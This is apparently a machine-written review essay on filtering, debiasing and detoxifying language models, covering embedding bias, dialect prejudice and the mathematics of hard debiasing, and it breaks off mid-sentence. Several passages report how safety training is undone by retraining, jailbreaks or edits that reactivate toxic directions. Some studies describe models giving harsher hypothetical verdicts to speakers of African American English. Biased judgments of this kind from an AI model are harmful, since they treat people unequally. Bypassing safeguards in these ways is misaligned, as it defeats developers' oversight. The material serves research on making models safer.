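# Filtering, Debiasing and Detoxifying Language Models: What the Evidence Shows About Usefulness and Brittleness

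## What filtering, debiasing and detoxifying change in a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word in a passage. A chat assistant writes its answers by repeatedly using those probabilities to pick the next word. The model learns the probabilities from a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, that includes racist abuse, stereotypes about women and men, and instructions for dangerous laboratory work as well as useful material. Data filtering, debiasing and detoxification are methods for keeping the harmful material from shaping what the model does. Data filtering removes documents, or parts of documents, before training. Debiasing changes a model, or the lists of numbers it uses to represent words, so that it no longer links social groups with stereotyped traits. Detoxification changes a model, or the procedure that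 picks its words, so that it produces less abusive or hateful text.

### From corpus to answer

Developers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Pretraining, the longest stage, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token in each sequence more probable. It does this by minimising the average of −log p(next token | tokens so far). This formula treats offensive and inoffensive text the same way, so if a slur follows some phrase 3% of the time in the corpus, the best possible prediction gives the slur a probability of 3%.

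Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example dialogues. Preference training comes next, using methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two answers more likely and the worse one less likely. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check. Post-training is much shorter than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models that went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and another 100 billion of "midtraining" on selected material. For the 32-billion-parameter version, everything up to the end of the pretraining stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9.

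*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) groups methods of controlling a model by whether they act on the pretraining data, during post-training, or while the model is running. Data filtering changes the pretraining data. Detoxification mostly happens later, when developers train the model on pairs of abusive and harmless continuations or alter its word choices as it generates text. Debiasing began as editing finished word vectors, and with current models it can also mean fine-tuning or editing the model's internal state. Changing the pretraining data is the most expensive option because developers have to retrain the model from scratch, but the model then cannot produce the missing information unless later training or the prompt supplies it.

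In practice, developers combine these methods. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers filtered sexual content and personal data out of the corpus, then trained a separate copy of the model for safety and merged its behaviour into the final model.

### Words and concepts as directions

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed list of numbers, a vector, and places words that occur in similar company close together. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined a popular embedding of Google News text with 300 numbers per word. They scaled every vector to length one and measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

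cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The formula multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

A toy space with two numbers per word shows how this works. In it, *she* is (0.6, 0.8), *he* is (−0.6, 0.8) and *nurse* is (0.28, 0.96). The cosine of *nurse* with *she* is 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96, or about 0.94, and with *he* it is 0.60. Subtracting *he* from *she* gives (1.2, 0), so the gender direction runs along the first number, which is 0.28 for *nurse*. Setting that number to zero and rescaling the vector to length one turns *nurse* into (0, 1), which has a cosine of 0.80 with both pronouns. The general form of this edit, a projection, works for any direction in any number of dimensions.

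In the real embedding, *nurse* and *receptionist* were among the occupations closest to the *she* end, and *captain* and *architect* were among those closest to the *he* end. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted gender-neutral words to be equally far from both pronouns, while *father* kept the gender it has by definition and words about football stayed near each other. They also pointed to bias that doesn't involve pronouns. *Receptionist* was much closer to *softball* than to *football*, plausibly because *receptionist* and *softball* both carry female associations.

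Current models compute a new vector for a word each time it is used in a different context. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that such a model has several dozen layers, each of which computes an internal state, or activation, for every position in the text. These activations draw on all earlier positions, so *nurse* gets a different vector in every sentence. The model produces its answer from the final layer's activation at the last position.

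Researchers have found a direction for toxicity too. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT2-medium, a small older model with 24 layers and internal vectors of 1,024 numbers. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads these vectors, to tell toxic from harmless online comments, and it correctly classified 94% of the comments held back for testing. The probe's weights form a vector, which gives the direction for toxicity. When the researchers subtracted a multiple of this vector from the last layer during generation, the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 23.6.

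*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) lists other concepts that researchers have located as single directions and used to control a model, including truth, refusal and sycophancy. But a single direction seldom captures everything about a concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes cases in which activations with and without a trait overlap considerably along the line between their averages, although a linear classifier separates them fairly well. In those cases, shifting activations along that line misses much of what distinguishes the two groups.

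### Why removing text counts as alignment

Cleaning a training corpus is part of alignment, the work of making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. A model imitates the text it is trained on, so removing the source of a behaviour may prevent that behaviour from forming. Refusal training, which teaches an assistant to turn down harmful requests, does not remove the source. EleutherAI, the research group behind one of the main filtering experiments, argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, is of little use against a model that lacks dangerous knowledge.

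Lee and colleagues found direct evidence that post-training can suppress a behaviour without removing it. They compared GPT2-medium before and after DPO training to make it less toxic. Every parameter block had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the vectors that promote abusive words were still there. The model had learned a small offset, spread over its layers, that kept its activations away from the regions that trigger those vectors. The researchers could make the model produce abusive text again by reactivating the vectors.

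That evidence comes from one small model and one training method. Laubrock's comparison covers six base models and their post-trained versions on two judgments unrelated to abuse: whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and whether a statement is true. There too, post-training mainly changed how the models turned their internal information into answers, but part of the change was in early layers, so it was not confined to the output.

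*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) gives another reason to expect relapse. It found that post-trained models drift back towards their pretraining behaviour under further fine-tuning, and that the effect is stronger in larger models and after more pretraining. The paper explains this by treating training as data compression. Under some simplifying assumptions, a small disturbance worsens the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size, so the fit to the alignment data suffers much more than the fit to the far larger pretraining data.

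None of this proves that filtering works better. A model trained without abusive text might fail to recognise abuse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports a similar problem in earlier studies, where models pretrained on less toxic text were harder to align on toxic requests. In the paper's own experiments, however, models trained with most medical text filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

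### Knowledge and disposition

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering affects knowledge of how to do something, such as growing a virus, differently from dispositions, such as a tendency to insult, stereotype or deceive. Their filter kept hazardous biology out of a model even after a good deal of retraining, while toxicity filters in other studies had given no such protection. They reason that precise facts come from a small subset of documents, and a model that never saw those documents has little to rebuild the facts from. Insults require no special information, and a model can learn the vocabulary from ordinary text such as film reviews.

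They offer this as speculation, and it needs at least one qualification, since filtering can shift dispositions somewhat. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, gave models scenarios in which an AI could act well or badly. A model trained on ordinary data chose badly 45% of the time, and one trained with most discussion of AI filtered out did so 31% of the time. When the corpus was left unfiltered and about 1% of synthetic stories about well-behaved AI was added, the figure fell to 9%, so adding data changed this disposition more than filtering did.

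Stereotypes are hard to classify using this distinction. The link between *nurse* and *she* is a disposition when it influences a hiring recommendation, but it also reflects who works as a nurse, and some researchers believe such associations are part of what the words mean.

### How a filter decides

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models. The methods they found include word lists, toxicity classifiers, lists of blocked web addresses, and quality filters that keep pages resembling a trusted source such as Wikipedia. A word list is easy to apply but crude, since a term like "pathogen" appears in textbooks as well as weapons manuals. A toxicity classifier scores each document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold.

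O'Brien and colleagues combined a word list with a classifier. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two terms from the list and passed without further review. A small classifier judged the rest, using less than 1% as much compute as training the model. In a stricter variant, they dropped the classifier and discarded every document the word list caught.

Two numbers describe how well a filter does. Recall is the share of harmful documents that it catches, and precision is the share of its catch that really is harmful. Precision depends heavily on how rare the harmful documents are. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus of 1,000,000 are harmful, and that a filter has 95% recall and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents:

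| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless documents | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Of the 10,940 documents the filter discards, 950 are harmful, a precision of about 9%. On a test set with 1,000 documents of each kind, the same filter would have a precision of 99%, so a good test score is a poor guide to what it will discard from real data. A higher threshold might cut recall to 80% and the false alarm rate to 0.1%. The filter would then discard only 999 harmless documents but leave in 200 harmful ones.

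Losing 9,990 harmless documents makes no noticeable difference if they are spread evenly over the corpus, because they are only 1% of the harmless text. But if most of them deal with infectious disease, or come from one community whose slang the filter misclassifies, the model loses much of its training text on that subject or in that dialect.

Text that slips through a filter can still affect the model. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from scraps of French inside English documents, which is an argument for filtering single tokens instead of whole documents. In their experiments, they either skipped the learning step for each flagged token or replaced the token with a placeholder, and still used the rest of the document.

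Filters also err when real documents differ from the ones their makers tested them on. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compared several classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large model working from written instructions did best on synthetic test documents. Yet when they added it as a second step behind a smaller classifier and filtered a real corpus, a model trained on the result did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering.

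### Three questions, and what "brittle" means

An unwanted trait may remain in a model even when its output is polite, and a probe may still detect it. Similarly, a word whose embedding is now equally far from those of *he* and *she* may keep its stereotyped neighbours. The usual test for whether knowledge has been removed is a multiple-choice exam. Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average, so complete removal should lower the score to about 25%, not zero.

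Researchers divide what a model might know into a forget domain, the subject it is meant not to know, and a retain domain, everything else. Damage to the retain domain tends to appear first in subjects close to the forget domain. Chen and colleagues found that when a weapons filter was overly aggressive, the model lost mostly knowledge of chemistry and biology. Standard benchmarks cover only part of the retain domain, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could affect a model in ways those tests do not detect.

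A change's durability can be measured by its tamper resistance, the amount of data and computing it takes to restore what the developer removed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Recovering the lost performance took about 80 dollars of computing, even for the largest model. That figure assumes the attacker already has the relevant data, which for some subjects is harder to get than the computing.

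A change that fails under such pressure is brittle, and it can fail in several ways:

- The inputs shift. A jailbreak, a few examples of bad behaviour in the prompt, or an unfamiliar dialect brings out what the developer's own tests did not.
- Someone retrains the model. Deliberate retraining uses the removed material itself, but harmless text can be enough. EleutherAI reports that fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid a leading post-training safeguard, while the filtered models regained nothing on the hazardous-biology test.
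- Someone who holds the weights edits them or the activations directly, as Lee and colleagues did to revive GPT2's toxicity.
- The missing information arrives by another route, such as a web search or a document in the prompt. EleutherAI's filtered models answered close to normally once the relevant abstract was in front of them.

A method can withstand one of these and fail against another. For example, the safeguard that the Wikipedia text undid had worked much better than filtering when the prompt contained abstracts.

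Work on these methods came in three overlapping waves. The first began in 2016, when Bolukbasi and colleagues published an algorithm for debiasing word embeddings. Toxic output became the main concern from 2020, when Gehman and colleagues released RealToxicityPrompts, the source of the provocative prompts that Lee and colleagues later used. Filtering out dangerous knowledge became a research subject of its own in August 2025, when O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues published their experiments within weeks of each other. Rathi and Radford studied the filtering of medical knowledge in early 2026, and Maiwald and colleagues studied the filtering of viral proteins that October.

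## Association tests: cultural bias as part of what words mean

In August 2016, weeks after Bolukbasi and colleagues published their debiasing algorithm, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) argued in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* that such edits were a poor remedy. They held that a machine that learns language from people's writing also learns their prejudices, and that removing those prejudices from its word vectors damages the information they contain about the world. Their evidence came from a new measurement, the Word Embedding Association Test. *Science* published the study in April 2017 under a milder title that omitted "necessarily".

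### How the test works

The test adapts the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists introduced in 1998 to measure associations that people may not report. Participants sort words into categories as fast as they can, and they are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed. Psychologists take the time difference as a sign of how closely the ideas are connected. Embeddings have no reaction times, so Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used the cosine similarity between word vectors instead.

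They took two sets of target words, X and Y (say, flowers and insects), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant). The association of a single word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive value means that w is closer, on average, to the pleasant words. The effect size d compares the two target sets:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − mean of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y] / [standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words w in X and Y]

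Suppose that two flowers score 0.10 and 0.06, and two insects score −0.04 and −0.08. The means are 0.08 and −0.06, and the standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.073, so d is about 1.92. The highest possible value of d is 2, which occurs when all the flowers share one score and all the insects share a lower one. If all four scores were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.92, because it measures the gap between the means relative to the spread of the scores.

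To check that a result wasn't due to chance, the researchers compared it with the differences from splitting the same target words into two equal sets in every other possible way. They used GloVe, a popular embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and took their word lists from published psychology studies so that they could not choose words to suit their case. They dropped some African American names that were too rare in the corpus, along with an equal number of European American ones.

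| Association tested | d in the embedding | d in the human IAT |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant words | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Musical instruments with pleasant words, weapons with unpleasant words | 1.53 | 1.66 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant words | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.81 | 0.72 |
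| Male terms with mathematics, female terms with arts | 1.06 | 0.82 |

The effect sizes in the two columns are not comparable. The spread in the human test comes from differences between people, while an embedding blends many authors into one set of vectors, so its spread is only between words. But all five associations run in the same direction in both columns, and the Google News embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had studied gave similar results.

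### True facts in the same vectors

A variant of the test compares a word's association score with a fact about the world. For 50 occupations, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues measured how much closer each word was to female terms than to male ones, and divided by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all those terms. This score had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 US labor statistics. For first names used by both sexes, such as Kelly and Taylor, the correlation with 1990 census figures was 0.84.

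Making *nurse* equally close to *he* and *she* therefore removes a fairly accurate labor statistic along with the stereotype.

An accurate statistic can still produce a wrong guess about a particular person. Turkish has one pronoun for both *he* and *she*. Google Translate at the time translated the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" as "He is a doctor", and the equivalent sentence about a nurse as "She is a nurse". Across the 50 occupations, the gender score of each occupation's word vector predicted the pronoun almost perfectly.

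### The argument against debiasing

In machine learning, "bias" can mean any prior information that a system brings to a new case, and no system could learn without some of it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use the word in this neutral sense and call a bias with harmful consequences "prejudice". An algorithm can't distinguish the two, because the same computation produces the preference for flowers and the preference for European American names. They conclude that "bias is meaning", and that nobody can use language meaningfully without taking on human bias.

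They add that views about which biases are prejudices change over time and differ between cultures. As an example, they note that people attach more stigma to mental illness than to physical illness, and they report the same association in embeddings. They ask whether this is a prejudice, and who should decide whether to correct it. A developer who edits the vectors applies a current view of prejudice to every product that uses them, and that view may later change.

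The same association can also be harmful in one use and necessary in another. Gender stereotypes about occupations would be bad in a program that assesses job applicants. But a historian needs those stereotypes to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work.

For these reasons they described debiasing as "fairness through blindness", because it changes what a system perceives but not how it acts on those perceptions. Prejudice can also return through proxies, which are other words that correlate with the group. They acknowledged that Bolukbasi and colleagues had considered indirect associations of this kind. They proposed leaving the representation intact and adding a separate component to govern action. People similarly absorb biased associations but still learn explicit rules, such as that prejudice is bad, or that gender no longer has to determine who has a career.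 The researchers had no algorithm for this and called for a long-term programme involving cognitive scientists and ethicists.

They also recommend choosing training corpora with as little prejudice as possible. This fits badly with the rest of their argument, because selecting the corpus also changes the representation, and somebody still has to decide what counts as prejudice.

Bryson had raised the question of who decides in a July 2016 blog post, *Should we let someone use AI to delete human bias?* Language has always changed, mostly through fashion and necessity but sometimes through deliberate efforts by editors, academics and bodies such as the Académie française. Bryson asked whether technology companies should now set the norms, and whether the law would regulate them. If people pick up usage from machines, debiasing becomes "injected subliminal cultural change". Bryson preferred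 to give people measurements of their own bias so they could change their culture deliberately.

### Replies, and a missing step

The computer scientist Hal Daumé III quickly objected to the slogan "bias is meaning" in the comments on *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the draft. He wrote that gender correlates with the words *doctor* and *nurse* but is not part of their definitions. If "meaning" is whatever an embedding records, the slogan is true only by definition. Bryson conceded that it might go too far to say that all bias is meaning, but defended the underlying view that a term's meaning is the set of expectations people have about its use. Another reader, Harald Korneliussen, observed that even an article attacking the association between men and programming would probably strengthen that association in an embedding.

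Bolukbasi and colleagues had answered the objection that embeddings merely reflect society, and that one should debias society instead, by arguing that software can also amplify bias. Suppose someone searches for a computer science PhD student at a university where John's and Mary's pages differ only in their names. An embedding that places computing terms closer to male names would rank John's page above Mary's, making women in the field harder to find. The researchers accepted that gender associations might be useful statistics in special cases, but recommended erring on the side of neutrality.

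In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) criticised the vocabulary used by both sides. They surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that "bias" covered very different things. "Racial bias" could mean that African American names are closer to unpleasant words in an embedding, or that a toxicity classifier marks tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first concerns how text portrays a group, and the second concerns how a system treats the group's own writing. They asked researchers to specify which system behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also distinguished allocational harms, in which a system distributes jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, in which it demeans a group or fails to recognise it, and insisted that representational harms are harmful in their own right.

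Their account of language also weakens Bryson's worry about imposed norms, because people already fight over usage. Some campaign for gender-fair language, and white speakers have insisted on keeping offensive place names over the objections of Indigenous speakers. A developer who leaves the vectors alone is also choosing norms, those of whoever wrote most of the corpus.

Even if every bias is information, not every system has to keep it. An examiner who marks papers without seeing the names gives up information on purpose. If an association is harmful in hiring but useful in history, a hiring tool can use an edited copy of the embedding while the historian uses the original. The argument against removing bias is strongest when a single edited representation has to serve all purposes. It therefore applies more to a chat assistant, which one company offers to both recruiters and historians,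 than to the embeddings of 2016.

The claim that debiasing necessarily harms meaning is also empirical, but Caliskan-Islam and colleagues did not measure the harm. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that debiasing changed scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy by less than half a point. Those tests do not cover the kind of knowledge at stake, such as the share of women in an occupation.

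The alternative also had a problem, because a word embedding is a table of numbers and cannot follow a rule. Chat models are closer to what Caliskan-Islam and colleagues wanted, since post-training restrains what the models express but leaves most of their learned associations in place. Researchers can therefore test how far that restraint extends.

### Dialect prejudice in chat models

Sociolinguists study attitudes to dialects with the matched guise technique, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, applied it to text. They placed a tweet t in a prompt such as "a person who says t tends to be" and measured the probability a model gave to adjectives like *intelligent* or *lazy*. They compared tweets in African American English with tweets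 in Standard American English. Their main set had 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, such as one that starts "I be so happy when I wake up" in the first dialect and "I am so happy" in the second. The prompts never mentioned race.

The study covered twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback, gave only positive adjectives. When dialect was the only cue, the adjectives these two models associated most strongly with the speakers were all negative. For most of the models, the stereotypes prompted by dialect were less favourable than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans, including those in a 1933 survey. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text showed that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the result.

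Hofmann and colleagues also set up hypothetical trials in which the defendant's tweet was the only evidence. The models convicted speakers of African American English in 68.7% of cases and speakers of Standard American English in 62.1%. When defendants were described as guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of Standard American English. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

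To examine the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which had been trained without it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of overt stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The average for covert stereotypes went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, but it fits the other results. Larger models processed the dialect better and showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice.

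Hofmann and colleagues think this is because people, including AI developers, recognise overt racism and so filter it out and train against it, while common feedback datasets include no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects. The feedback may even make the bias worse. According to earlier research summarised in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), reward models, the programs that score a chat model's answers during training, often give higher scores to mainstream English than to African American English and are about 4% less accurate on the latter.

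Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The gap in ratings between dialects grew when a model rated both versions together, as it would when ranking candidates, although the increase was less consistent in other Llama versions.

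Naming the dialect in the prompt made the gap even larger. The researchers say this contradicts the finding by Hofmann and colleagues that overt prejudice was milder than covert prejudice. The two findings may be compatible, since Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labeled the dialect of a piece of writing. A model may have learned to produce favorable descriptions of the group without learning to treat its dialect the same way.

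Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by fine-tuning models to score each African American English tweet as they had scored its standard version. For Llama 3.1 8B, this narrowed the gap between the two versions on traits such as intelligence, politeness and articulation when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it rated them side by side.

### Word associations in models that pass bias tests

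*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the IAT into a prompt. The researchers gave a model two group words, such as *girl* and *boy*, and a shuffled list of other words, and told it to write one of the group words after each word in the list. The score adds the share of *girl* pairings that fit the stereotype to the share of *boy* pairings that fit it, and subtracts 1. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 is the maximum. In one run, GPT-4 attached *girl* to seven words, five from the humanities, and *boy* to seven words, five scientific, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

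GPT-4 had looked almost free of bias on existing benchmarks. On one set of questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time. But in a typical run of the association test, it assigned all eight positive words to *white* and all eight negative ones to *black*. The researchers tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found consistent bias on 19. Bigger models tended to show more bias.

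A follow-up paper, *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), came close to testing blindness against awareness directly. It compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. On explicit prompts, the model had to say how far it agreed that, for instance, *black* is related to *revolver*. On implicit prompts, it had to match *black* and *white* with *wallet* and *revolver*. Post-training cut biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised biased answers to the implicit prompts from 64.1% to 91.4%, where an unbiased model would score 50%. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the two colour words, the post-trained model's figure was only 38.5%.

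Sun and colleagues found an explanation in the internal activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B. In ambiguous prompts, the post-trained model represented *black* and *white* as colours, while the base model represented them about equally as colours and as races. They infer that the model's learned restraint takes effect only when the model represents the prompt as involving race.

The researchers then made the 8B model more aware of race by fine-tuning it on 431 examples in which ambiguous uses of *black* and *white* turned out to refer to race. This lowered implicit bias from 97.3% to 42.4%, and explicit bias fell too. *Aligned but Blind* also reports that fine-tuning every layer raised the share of questions the model failed to answer clearly from 0.7% to 16.8%. The share was 3.7% when the researchers changed only the early layers.

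This is good evidence that adding awareness can work where training against biased answers had failed, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues would have predicted, but it comes from only one family of models and one pair of ambiguous words. It is also debatable whether matching the colour black with unpleasant words is a racial association. Sun and colleagues count it as one whenever a reader could plausibly take it that way.

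If restraint depends on detecting the issue, it might help to have a model reason, which means writing intermediate steps before it answers. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the word association test with and without reasoning. They used fifteen stereotypes on which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias.

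| Models | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two different models, so the Claude result is cleaner evidence. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words such as *restore* and *cause*, which are neutral in themselves but usually appear alongside positive or negative words. Reasoning produced no corresponding reduction for these words. The associations seem to remain, with some models overriding them when they detect a social stereotype. This roughly matches the division between knowledge and action that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues proposed, but the Gemini and Llama results show that reasoning alone does not guarantee it. All of these models are more than a year old, and newer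 ones may behave differently.

### From associations to decisions

None of these scores measures what happens to a real applicant or defendant. This was already true in 2016, when Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took names from a field experiment in which economists had sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with European American names brought 50% more interview invitations than those with African American names. In the embedding, European American names were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. But the researchers assumed that closeness to pleasant words stands in for an invitation, and did not test a hiring program.

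Psychologists have the same problem with the human IAT. Apsel and Jones describe a long dispute over whether it measures personal attitudes or just the regularities of a person's surroundings. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite a finding that people's IAT scores did not predict how cooperatively they behaved in a laboratory. They took this as a hopeful sign that people's actions can differ from their associations. The finding is equally a reason not to use association scores to predict harm.

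Bai and colleagues tested whether models' word associations were related to their decisions. In one case, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Models made stereotyped choices on 19 of the 21 topics, though the bias was weaker than in the word association test. With each one-point rise in GPT-4's association score, the odds of a discriminatory decision rose by a factor of about 2.7.

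That figure probably overstates the connection. The researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt, so it made the decision with its word pairings already in context. The decisions also mirrored the content of the word lists, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge makes the test less realistic. When they asked about one person at a time, much of the bias disappeared. GPT-4 endorsed science for female students 91% of the time and humanities 100%. A recruiter might therefore see less bias when a model scores applications one at a time than when it ranks them against each other.

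Few researchers have directly addressed allocational harm, the unfair allocation of resources or opportunities. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed in 2020, 30 gave it as a motive, and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The hypothetical trials of Hofmann and colleagues are closer to a consequential decision, but they base the verdict on a single tweet, which a real court would not do.

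Association tests can also miss biases, because their word lists come from stereotypes that psychologists have documented in people. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, report that models can form new biases as they explore their options, which a list of known stereotypes would not reveal.

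## Mathematical results: what removing a direction from the vector space guarantees

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argued that removing bias from word vectors necessarily removes information about the world. Part of that claim can be tested mathematically, because most debiasing methods are linear algebra. For some of these methods, researchers have worked out exactly what is removed and what other information is unavoidably lost. The proofs apply to the vectors, not to the behaviour of a product built on them.

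### Hard debiasing

The algorithm that Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016 starts by finding a gender direction. The difference between the vectors for *she* and *he* gives one estimate, but any single pair is unreliable because words can have other meanings. *Man* is also a verb and an exclamation, and *grandfather* can mean to exempt from a new rule. The researchers therefore took ten gendered pairs, subtracted each pair's average from its two vectors, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the resulting vectors vary most. One direction accounted for most of the variation, which would not happen with random vectors. Below, g is the vector of length one in that direction.

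The next step, neutralising, applies to every word that has no gender by definition. It replaces the word's vector w with

w′ = w − (w · g) g

and rescales the result to length one. The product w · g measures how far w extends along g. Because g · g = 1, the new vector satisfies w′ · g = w · g − w · g = 0, so nothing is left along the gender direction.

*Grandmother* and *grandfather* may also differ in ways other than gender, which could leave a neutral word such as *babysit* closer to one of them. The last step, equalising, averages the two vectors, removes the average's gender component to get a shared part ν, and places the words on either side of it:

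e = ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

The square root keeps each vector at length one. For example, in a toy space with one coordinate for gender and one for childcare, *grandmother* could be (−0.6, 0.8), *grandfather* (0.8, 0.6) and *babysit* (0, 1). *Babysit* then has a cosine of 0.8 with *grandmother* and 0.6 with *grandfather*. The average of the pair is (0.1, 0.7), so ν is (0, 0.7), and the new vectors are (−0.71, 0.7) and (0.71, 0.7). *Babysit* now has a cosine of 0.7 with both.

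Every neutral word has exactly the same dot product with both members of any equalised pair. A neutral word has w · g = 0, so its product with either member is w · ν. But equalising can also remove useful distinctions. For example, a language model ought to rate "to grandfather a regulation" as more likely than "to grandmother a regulation". Bolukbasi and colleagues offered a softer version, with a setting that balances bias removal against staying close to the original embedding.

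### What neutral words still share

This guarantee does not cover the relationship between two neutral words. Suppose a space has coordinates for gender, care work and office work, where negative gender values are female. Let *nurse* be (−0.5, 0.8, 0.1), *receptionist* (−0.5, 0.6, 0.4) and *captain* (0.5, −0.6, 0.5). Neutralising sets each word's gender coordinate to zero.

| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
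|---|---|---|
| *nurse* and *receptionist* | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| *nurse* and *captain* | −0.77 | −0.68 |
| *receptionist* and *captain* | −0.50 | −0.28 |

The old grouping remains because care work correlates with gender in these three words, so a program could still use the care-work coordinate to separate the formerly female words from the formerly male one. Later tests found the same kind of clustering in real debiased embeddings.

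Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender can link neutral words to each other, and proposed a measure of it. For two vectors of length one, with w⊥ and v⊥ for what remains after removing their gender components, it is

β(w, v) = [w · v − cos(w⊥, v⊥)] / (w · v)

In the Google News embedding, removing the gender component eliminated 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball*, and 20% of the similarity between *bookkeeper* and *softball*. Before debiasing, both occupations were among the five closest to the *softball* end of a line from *softball* to *football*. Afterwards, only *bookkeeper* was still among the five.

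For *nurse* and *receptionist* in the toy space, β is only 3%. β counts only what lies along g, so it doesn't count the shared care-work coordinate as bias. Some of that coordinate is legitimate, since nurses do look after people. But if *receptionist* got part of its care-work value from stereotyped writing about women, β wouldn't count that part as bias either.

### Iterative nullspace projection

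One response is to keep removing directions until the grouping is gone. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, trained a linear classifier to predict gender from word vectors. Such a classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Its weights form a vector v, and the projection

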